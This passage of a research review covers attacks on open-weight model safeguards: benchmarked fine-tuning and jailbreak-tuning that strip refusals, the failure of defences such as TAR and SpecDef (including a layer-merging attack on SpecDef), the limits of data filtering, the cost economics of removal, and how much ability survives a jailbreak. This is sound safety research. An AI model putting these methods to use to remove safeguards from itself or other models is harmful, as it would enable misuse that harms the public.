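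Two of the nine kinds of tampering are fine-tuning on harmless examples, in which a user weakens the refusals by accident. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, some directly and one in another language. Three of the six also teach the model to comply when a request is framed in a certain way, which Hossain and colleagues call jailbreak-tuning. The ninth alters the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights.

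Another language model scores harm by checking whether each answer is a refusal and rating how specific and convincing it is. The 10% limit on lost ability is measured with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. This single test is a narrow measure, but it tracked some other abilities fairly well. When tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

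The safeguards failed in all 21 models. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, every model's most harmful result within the ability limit was above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84, but direct fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would gain little from knowing which method is best.

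The attack that maximised harm without regard to ability cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. But attackers could usually get nearly as much compliance from a model that kept its abilities.

TAR did best of the five published defences, as the table shows. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, was the only other one to show any benefit.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Highest harm score after tampering | Refusals after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
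|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 10% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | 18% |

TAR's refusals survived more often, but the model had lost 60% of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it. Part of that loss came from formatting, because the model often left out the letter of its chosen answer. When a second model read the answers, the score rose to 24%, still far below the others. The ability limit is also relative to each model's own starting point, so an attack on TAR counted as a success if the model still scored about 16%. TAR therefore leaves both attackers and honest users with a much weaker model than before.

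The CRL defence helped against accidental tampering. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Malicious attacks eliminated this difference.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, producing a separate set of 21 defended models. Four of the defences changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04 on the two models that already had safety or instruction training. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten options, but harm scores still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

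Some of these failures may come from poor settings, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning a defence called Booster lowered the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, harm scores for both defences were still at least 0.82, with or without tuning. The defences may be worth having against careless users, who are more common than determined attackers, but determined attackers will get the same model.

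A model can also have a low harm score because it is less capable. After tampering, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. Scores also rose with model size in a smaller set of tests, where the same type of attack reached 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.93 on the 70-billion-parameter version. These models are old by late-2026 standards, but the results give no reason to expect that refusals become harder to remove as models improve.

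### Simulating longer attacks

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps because longer ones take too much computing power. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a defence that makes longer simulations practical. It runs a long attack once, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for many rounds of defence. Each round trains the model to refuse both with and without the attacker's change added to its weights.

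A theorem in the paper explains why length should help. As the defender trains, each adjustment is only an estimate of the one that would best counter the real attack. For small training steps, the relative error of the estimate is at most about

η · (M₁ · T_real + M₂ · G · (T_real − T_sim))

T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, and η is the step size. The other letters are constants that describe how quickly the training signals change as the weights move. If the attacker takes 500 steps, the difference in the last bracket is 436 when the defender simulates 64 steps and zero when the defender simulates all 500.

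But the first term grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulation is, so the theorem offers less assurance against longer attacks. It also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the same data the attacker uses.

In experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER had the lowest attack success rate in all nine combinations of attack data and test questions. Attacks succeeded on 16% of requests in its best case and 71% in its worst, compared with 25% and 76% for ordinary safety training in the same two cases. With some attack data, then, PATCHER added little protection beyond ordinary safety training.

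TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine combinations, with attack success rates between 72% and 97%, although it had been the best published defence in TamperBench. The two studies used different models and different versions of TAR, and neither explains the reversal. A ranking of defences from one set of tests may not hold in another.

### Are the tests as strict as those for watermarks?

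Qi and colleagues compare a good safeguard claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. It specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and doesn't cover anyone with better tools. Claims about safeguards have often been much looser. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by outsiders show that the best defences withstand several hundred.

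Watermark research has had the same problem, for example with Stable Signature and the watermark placed in a model's output biases. In both fields, the people who first tested a defence wanted it to succeed, and they used attacks that didn't take into account how it worked.

Qi and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which testers design against the particular defence. TamperBench only partly meets this standard, because it searches for good attack settings for each model but uses general attacks. A tester who studied a defence closely, as Qi and colleagues studied TAR, might do more damage, so a good score in TamperBench wouldn't show that a defence is safe.

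Some tampering needs no training, so the range of attacks used to test a safeguard matters as much as their quality. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) showed that defences designed and tested against fine-tuning can fail against other simple changes.

TamperBench is stricter about quality than most watermark studies. It holds every attack to the same 10% limit, whereas watermark researchers have used pixel error, perceptual distance, language-model judges and human reviewers, with no common minimum. But a watermark study measures the quality of the picture or essay that the attacker wants. MMLU-Pro measures general ability, and TamperBench's harm score is higher for answers that sound specific and convincing, so neither shows whether a dangerous answer is correct.

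Reporting the worst case instead of the average makes a large difference in both fields. In tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the most effective pairing of text watermark and editing tool removed the mark nearly three times as often as the average pairing. The average is still useful for watermarks, because a detector that catches most careless cheats is worth running. But one successful attack on a published model is enough to give everyone else a copy without the safeguard, so TamperBench reports the highest harm score that any attack achieved. Picking the best of 40 runs probably overstates the harm a little, because the best run may have been partly lucky. For the same reason, small differences between defences mean little.

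Harm scores depend on the grader, so safeguard research has no equivalent of a watermark detector's false-positive rate. A detector's threshold has a fixed statistical meaning, which lets two teams compare detection rates at 1% false positives. When Hossain and colleagues used a second automatic grader, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. These scores make TAR look far more effective than the first grader's worst-case scores, which were 0.76 for TAR and 0.88 for the undefended model.

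## Can any method guarantee that retraining away a safeguard will be slow?

No known method guarantees that retraining away a safeguard will be slow for an attacker who understands the defence. Researchers have tried making a model's weights hard to train and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2026 one research group proved a limit on each approach. Both limits are narrower than the theorem that any watermark on an output can be removed. Neither rules out every safeguard.

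### What a guarantee would have to say

An experiment can only put an upper limit on recovery time, the number of training updates an attacker needs to restore a suppressed ability. If one attack succeeds after 300 updates, recovery takes at most 300, but a better attack might need only 30. Claims based on experiments alone therefore tend to shrink when outsiders test them, as Hossain and colleagues observe.

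A guarantee has to be a lower limit, and it has to hold for every attack in a stated family. In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues call this a certificate and write it as

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ, A) for every attack *A* in the family

Here τ(θ, A) is the recovery time of a model with weights *θ* under attack *A*. The term γ(θ) is a property of the released model, such as how much it reveals about a forbidden subject, and *B* converts that property into a number of updates. Any successful attack needs at least one update, so a certificate that guarantees only one is worthless.

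### Why sharp curvature slows training

Each fine-tuning update moves the weights a short step in a direction calculated to reduce the model's error, and the attacker chooses the step size. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the error forms a narrow valley, and a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side.

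Suppose the error along one direction is ½*cu*², where *u* is the distance from the best value and *c* is the curvature. A gradient descent update with step size *s* turns *u* into (1 − *sc*)*u*. If *c* is 10, a step size of 0.1 reaches the best value in one update, but a step size of 0.3 turns *u* into −2*u*, so the distance doubles with every update. Training converges only if *s* is below 2/*c*.

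The steepest direction limits progress in all the others. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 10,000 and the attacker needs to move along one with a curvature of 1, a step size of 1/10,000 closes only 0.01% of the remaining distance per update. It then takes about 6,900 updates to halve that distance. If the steepest curvature were 10, a step size of 0.1 would halve it in seven updates.

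Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a paper from February, build a defence on this effect. They start from a standard result for smooth, bowl-shaped errors. In the worst case, the best method that uses only slopes needs about

√(2LD²/ε)

updates, where *L* is the largest curvature, *D* is the distance to the best weights and *ε* is the error the attacker will accept. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 multiplies this number by 100. But the formula describes the hardest errors with a given curvature, and a real model may be easier to train, so it isn't yet a certificate for any particular model.

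Increasing the distance in the formula should also slow an attacker, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to push them further away haven't worked. A developer could also try to trap the attacker in a poor solution, but such traps seem to be rare in large networks and are hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to training.

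### A model that behaves the same but resists training

The defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's behaviour. A toy model that computes a·b·x gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. If the error is ½(abx − y)², where *y* is the right answer and *x* is 1, the curvature for *b* is a², so it rises from 1 to 1,000,000. A step size small enough to keep *b* stable then hardly moves *a*. In this toy model, *b* could correct the output by itself, but a large network has to change in many directions at once to learn a subject.

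SpecDef makes the same kind of change to whole layers. Every layer stretches its input more in some directions than in others. SpecDef greatly increases the largest stretches in a few layers and adds a layer next to each of them to cancel the increase. Rosati and colleagues prove that the model's largest curvature is at least a layer's largest stretch times a factor that depends on the neighbouring layers. The change takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. In their tests, it changed benchmark scores by at most about one point.

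SpecDef doesn't remove knowledge or add refusals, so a developer has to combine it with another safeguard. The February paper pairs it with the unlearning method ELM and compares the result with ten earlier defences. The attacker retrained each model at several step sizes, stopping when the model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions or after 510 updates. The table shows some of the earlier defences, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

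| Defence | Score before attack | Updates needed at the best step size | Updates needed at the smallest step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 10 | 93 |
| ELM | 20% | 20 | 120 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 | more than 510 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | more than 510 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | more than 510 |

A developer who tested TAR only at the smallest step size would have seen a score of 31% after 510 updates and might have called the defence a success.

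With SpecDef at full strength, no attack recovered the knowledge. At every step size, the model broke down within about ten updates on average, and its score stayed near 20%. Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown as a success for the defender, which is reasonable because the attacker wants a working model. An attacker could try still smaller steps, but below a certain size, which depends on the precision of the attacker's arithmetic, rounding erases the updates. Three training methods that adapt to curvature also failed against strong versions of SpecDef. Weak versions can speed training up, because moderately higher curvature also makes the slopes steeper.

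SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights. By October the group had followed it with a method that targets particular kinds of training data, but its guarantees depend on stated assumptions about the attack.

### What an informed attacker can do

An attacker can rewrite a model too. Rosati and colleagues admit that an attacker who recognises SpecDef's extra layers can merge them back into their neighbours. The February paper proves a limit for a whole family of defences, so hiding the layers better wouldn't solve the problem.

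A defence belongs to this family if it can raise the largest curvature as high as the developer likes while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. The theorem covers feed-forward networks with bounded inputs, whose activation functions (the simple operations between layers) barely amplify signals or their rates of change. In such a network, any defence in the family has to work by changing the weight matrices. Let *M* be the largest stretch in any of the network's *n* layers. An attacker can reduce it to

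M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)·n simple layers, so that *k* moderate stretches replace each huge one.

If *M* is 1,000,000 and *k* is 3, no layer stretches its input by more than a factor of 100, and the attacker has added two layers for every original one. The attacker's model grows in proportion to *k*, and the defender has to square *M* to make the attacker double *k*. Squaring *M* takes almost no extra work, but the defender can't keep doing it because computers can't represent arbitrarily large numbers.

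Rosati and colleagues tried the attack on a model with 360 million parameters after applying SpecDef to all its layers. At the strongest setting, undoing the defence raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attacker could easily meet those requirements for such a small model. A similar increase for a very large model would exclude people with little hardware, but probably not a government.

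The theorem extends to other common designs under further technical assumptions. Rosati and colleagues also claim more broadly that the attack works against any safeguard meant to slow harmful training. That claim relies partly on their argument against traps and distance, which cites earlier findings and isn't a proof. The theorem doesn't cover safeguards that change what the model knows, because they change its outputs. It also doesn't cover protections that don't depend on slow training, such as secure hardware and encryption, which the February paper suggests exploring.

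### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the most direct way to change what a model knows, which is to filter its training data. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter began with a list of key terms, which another language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. The keyword check flagged 8.4% of the training documents, and the strictest version of the filter discarded all of them. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

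The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On biosecurity questions, they did no better than chance when software scored each answer separately, so the models couldn't compare the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. They estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored the forbidden knowledge in a model with one of those later safeguards, but not in the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering had kept most of the knowledge out, while the later safeguard had only hidden it.

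The results are averages over four attacks, so the strongest attack may have recovered more. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous text in the prompt. A safeguard added after pretraining helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data.

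### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues asked whether a model's missing knowledge could certify that retraining will be slow. They measured missing knowledge by the mutual information between the model's weights and a set of documents, which is how much one reveals about the other. This is zero if the documents are chosen at random and left out of training, and nothing else in the training depends on them. The researchers proved that zero mutual information implies nothing about how fast an attacker can teach the model the documents' subject.

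The simplest example is a model that has to repeat its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1. The model computes a·x, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It always answers 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², and a single update with step size 1 moves *a* to 1, which makes the model perfect. A certificate based only on missing information has to cover this model, so it can't guarantee that retraining will take more than one update.

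Suppose the model computes a·b·x instead. The model with a = 0 and b = 1 behaves identically to the one with a = 0 and b = 0, and the two reveal equally little. Ordinary fine-tuning again recovers the first in one update. It never makes progress on the second, because changing either weight alone has no effect on the output.

Large models are far more complicated, but they too can be quick to learn things they don't know. A model that has read nothing about a particular pathogen, for example, may know enough general biology to learn about it quickly. In an experiment with a very small language model, a version that had never trained on the target task learned it in about 75 updates, while a version that had learned the task and then unlearned it took about 252. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first version was also much worse at other tasks. In the one run that tested it, rewriting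 the unlearned model without changing its outputs cut the number of updates needed to relearn the task from 280 to 25.

If a certificate is based on a quantity that such rewriting leaves unchanged, it must hold for every equivalent version of the model. It therefore can't guarantee a recovery time longer than that of the version that recovers fastest.

### The new test of *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in a similar way. They rescaled pairs of internal weights so that the changes cancelled out, which kept the outputs the same but altered how fast the models learned. The attack trained each model on WMDP biosecurity questions in three runs of 293 updates each. The table shows average scores and the median number of updates before a model first answered 60% of the training questions correctly.

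| Model | Score on training questions | Score on 100 new questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's disadvantage. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the weights happened to be scaled, and that filtering may have little or no effect of its own.

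That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. On new questions, which better show whether a model has learned the subject, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models fell from about 15 points to 6. With only 100 questions, a 6-point gap could be due to chance, but so could part of the reduction. The experiment also didn't test an unfiltered model rescaled to learn fast. By the paper's own standard, a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model, and the unfiltered one might have pulled ahead again.

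The two studies also ran different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, whereas the October attack used 293 updates on questions in the same format as the test. A model can improve at these questions without learning any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, about the same as the filtered model's score on new questions in October.

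Even so, the critique shows that a change to the weights that takes little compute can make a filtered model learn faster, so the model's original recovery time isn't a safe lower limit. The group's February comparison also supports this. At the best step size tested, the strictly filtered model passed 60% after about 126 updates, nearly twice as long as TAR lasted but far fewer than 10,000 steps. As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the October paper.

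### Other tests of filtering

Developers have sometimes cited the filtering of pretraining data as a reason it is safe to publish a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). It summarizes *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), in which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance.

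Retraining the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose steeply with model size, so filtering might be a bigger obstacle in much larger models. But each result comes from a single training run, and the attacker's data was free because most protein sequences are public.

*Deep Ignorance* describes the 10,000 steps of training as an amount its models withstood, but Maiwald and colleagues treat the same amount as enough to recover the lost performance. They put the cost of one such attack at less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

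Actively suppressing a subject during pretraining may add to the protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then interrupted training at regular intervals with an update that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one.

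| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine throughout training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, with almost no loss on general text. In the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, it only tripled the work. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's lead over the token-filtered model had disappeared by the end of the attack.

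Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best step size they found for each model, which answers the simplest form of the October critique. But one step size can't correct for weights that are badly scaled relative to each other, so part of the gain might disappear if an attacker rescaled the weights. Their result is a measurement, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and doesn't give a lower limit on how long other attacks would take.

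### How these limits compare with the watermark theorems

The proofs about watermarks and safeguards differ in how much they cover and in what they assume.

| Result | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk theorem (Zhang and colleagues) | Removal of any watermark on an output | The attacker can judge quality and make small edits, and these edits connect the good answers |
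| Coding limit (Francati and colleagues) | Watermarks that rely on a hidden code | The edits change more than a fixed share of the code's symbols |
| Bias watermark (Christ and colleagues) | A guarantee that removing one mark takes a large change | The attacker doesn't know the original biases |
| Curvature limit (Rosati and colleagues, February) | Defences that raise curvature without changing the model's outputs | The network meets the technical assumptions, and the attacker can train a larger model |
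| Information limit (Rosati and colleagues, October) | Certificates based only on missing information | The certificate must hold for ordinary fine-tuning and for every model with the same information value |

Only the random-walk theorem is nearly universal, and it has no counterpart for safeguards. The curvature limit most resembles Barak and colleagues' theorem about software marks that leave a program's function unchanged. SpecDef also leaves a model's function unchanged, and its protection comes entirely from how the developer represents the model. An attacker who can represent the same model differently can remove that protection. Unlike the older theorem, the curvature limit needs no obfuscator, and it specifies how much larger the model has to become.

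The information limit concerns proofs, and doesn't show how to remove any particular safeguard. A filtered model may still be slow to retrain, but to guarantee this, a developer has to prove something about how the model learns. The proof would have to bound the progress of every allowed attack throughout training, even as the model's internal features change, and hold for all equivalent versions of the weights. Nobody has proved such a bound for a safeguard in a large language model.

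There is no proof in the other direction either. Many defences have failed, but no theorem says that retraining must always be cheap.

Missing knowledge provides one kind of protection that the October paper leaves intact. If the weights are independent of a set of facts, nobody can work those facts out from the weights alone, however long they try. An attacker must therefore get the facts elsewhere, but there is no proven minimum for how long training on them must then take.

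## When does removal cost enough to deter an attacker?

The cost of removal can deter attackers if it exceeds what they stand to gain, even when no proof guarantees that cost. Watermarks on single outputs sometimes meet this condition, because an attacker may have to repeat the work for every picture or essay. Safeguards in open-weight models rarely do, because one person can remove them and share the modified model with everyone else. In recent tests, the most capable models also kept most of their ability after an attack, although developers had hoped the damage would make them useless.

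### What the attacker weighs up

Removal can cost an attacker quality, computing power, skill, time and the risk of being caught. In a simple model, it pays if

q·V − C − p·L > S

V is what the picture, text or model would be worth to the attacker if the protection were removed without any loss of quality, and *q* is the share of that value left after the attack. C is the cost of the attack in computing power, skilled work and time. The attacker has a chance *p* of being caught and would then lose L. S is the net gain from the attacker's best alternative, such as using another model without the safeguard, and is zero if there is no alternative.

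Suppose V is $100, the attack preserves 90% of it and costs $20, and the attacker has a 5% chance of losing $200. The attacker's expected gain from removal is then 90 − 20 − 10 = $60. If an unprotected substitute brings $65, the attacker will use that instead. The developer may be satisfied because nobody misused its product, but the attacker still gains $65, and would gain the same amount if removal cost more.

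The computing costs are often tiny. The image attacks priced earlier cost about 0.06 to 3 cents per picture. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites similarly low figures for removing safeguards. In one experiment, researchers compromised a closed model's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

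The first attacker needs skill, but other people can reuse that skill once somebody has put it into a program. The risk of being caught is harder to avoid, at least for attackers who work on other people's systems. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an OpenAI model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking exercises. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private machine while searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

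Not every attacker makes this calculation. Some, such as the toolmaker Guillaume Meyer, object to a watermark on principle, and it is hard to estimate how difficult or expensive removal would have to be to deter them.

### One thousand pictures and one model

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs add up. One attacker wants to remove the watermark from 1,000 pictures. Each removal costs $2, mostly to pay a person to check the result, and each clean picture is worth $1, so the attacker would spend $2,000 to get $1,000 worth of pictures. Another attacker spends $2,000 to remove a model's safeguard and shares the model with 10,000 people, who each get $1 worth of help from it, or $10,000 in total.

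| | Pictures | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one removal | $2 | $2,000 |
| Number of removals | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total gain | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain minus cost | −$1,000 | $8,000 |
| Removal stops paying above | $1 per picture | $10,000 in all |

An attacker who removes watermarks from pictures and one who tampers with a model spend the same amount, but only the first has a reason to give up. Processing more pictures doesn't help the first attacker, because the cost grows as fast as the gain. The second attacker's cost is spread over everyone who uses the altered model, so it is 20 cents per user with 10,000 users and would fall to 2 cents with 100,000. To deter the second attacker, a developer would have to know in advance how many people would download the altered model.

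The person who does the tampering may never collect the $10,000, since most of the gain goes to the users. But this does little to protect the developer, because if one person is willing to pay $2,000 for any reason, the other 10,000 only have to download a file.

The risk of being caught also adds up differently. If each cleaned picture has an independent 1% chance of exposing the attacker, at least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly do so. Someone who shares a model risks exposure once, when uploading it, and people who run it at home reveal nothing until they act on its answers.

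A watermark can also belong in the second column. Suppose the first attacker spends the $2,000 on a tool that removes the watermark for 1 cent per picture. The first thousand pictures then cost $2,010, so the attacker still loses money on them, but the next thousand cost $10, and other people can use the tool as well. Fine-tuning an image generator to stop adding the watermark has the same effect, because every later picture comes out without one. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the attacker can reuse the work, which is nearly always possible when the safeguard is in published weights.

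### The price of the nearest substitute

Someone who needs a fake photograph of a flood can use an image generator that adds no watermark, so a strong watermark on one company's pictures mostly affects which generator that person picks. But an attacker who wants to pass off a particular watermarked picture as a photograph must remove the watermark.

For open-weight models, the substitutes are the other models that anyone can download. Wallace and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with three of them, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi series) and Alibaba (the Qwen series). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore judged that publishing the weights carried little marginal risk, meaning it would add little to what attackers could already do.

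The comparison probably overstated that risk, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model for harm. The other models might also have scored higher if they had been fine-tuned the same way.

However, a standard based on marginal risk can let small increases accumulate. If every new open model scores two points higher than the best earlier one, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

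Gomes instead argues that, because substitutes exist, people may move to unmonitored services and informal channels if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative. As partial evidence, Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey shows that people get around bans, but it doesn't show that restrictions increase serious harm, since employees who want a more convenient chatbot are not much like attackers.

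### How much ability survives a jailbreak?

An attacker can also get past a safeguard without changing the model by using a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether the resulting answers are any good.

This is hard to measure with dangerous questions, because judging the answers takes an expert and researchers rarely have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and made models treat them as forbidden. They trained or instructed the models to refuse mathematics in some tests, and reworded the problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking in others. They also reworded problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, to check that odd wording alone didn't cause the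 errors.

They defined the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy without the safeguard − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without the safeguard

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. The tax reached 92% for one attack on mathematics. At that rate, a model that normally solves 90% of problems would solve about 7%. With other attacks there was almost no loss, and an attack's success at getting answers did not predict whether the answers were right.

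Fine-tuning was one of the attacks that largely preserved accuracy. The large accuracy losses from other attacks therefore do little to protect an open-weight model, because someone who has the weights can fine-tune it instead.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that larger Claude models lost less. It tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. On five sets of biology and science questions, the average relative loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

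The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguised the request in a code, and the more capable models were better at decoding it. In the earlier study, the most damaging attack had another model rewrite the question. If the rewrite drops a necessary fact, even a very capable model can't answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak, since a determined attacker would try several versions and use the best one.

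Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the attack got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the filter that screens conversations with Claude. Making this attack better at evading the filter did not make the answers worse. They conclude that developers should not count on attacks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

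### Quality on the task that matters

Hossain and colleagues concede that an attacker with one narrow task may not mind a loss of general ability. If tampering lowers a model's general score from 80% to 60% but its score on the attacker's task only from 50% to 48%, TamperBench's limit would exclude the attack even though it served the attacker's purpose.

A test can also understate how much an attacker loses by tampering. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which must succeed. If tampering lowers the success rate per step from 99% to 95%, the chance of completing the task falls from 82% to 36%. A test of single questions would show a loss of about 4%, while the attacker would complete fewer than half as many tasks. Checking and repeating failed steps would recover some of that loss but take more time.

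The Anthropic study contains some evidence of this effect. The average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific reasoning, and 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions, which mostly test recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a selection of jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because they tested only five question sets and one agent task. In the older study, jailbreaks did not reduce performance more on harder mathematics problems.

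### What OpenAI got out of its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build an equally capable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate the attacker's.

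Further training lowered refusals to nearly 0% while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks, so the loss of quality that might have deterred an attacker was negligible. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser. The released model had scored zero on a test of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%, though it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

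Most of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. An attacker with much less money could probably have achieved much of that gain. In cybersecurity, the extra training added little. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there was no safeguard to remove. Neither version could break into the larger simulated networks without hints.

The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on most of OpenAI's internal tests and about the same as o3 on outside biology tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it had not reached the company's "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

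This is a good way to test a release because it measures what the model can do once the safeguard is gone. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues say that better data or tools might have brought out more capability. The reassuring part of the result also depended on the 2025 model's modest abilities. The refusals did nothing to limit the damage, so the same test on a more capable model could end differently.

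### Models that ruin themselves when retrained

If tampering normally leaves a model's abilities intact, a developer can try to design the model so that tampering destroys them. Self-destructing models are meant to work normally until someone fine-tunes them for harm, and then to become useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a version called SEAM.

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights against the gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful examples and the gradient for ordinary ones point in opposite directions. A small step that reduces the error on harmful examples then changes the error on ordinary ones by about

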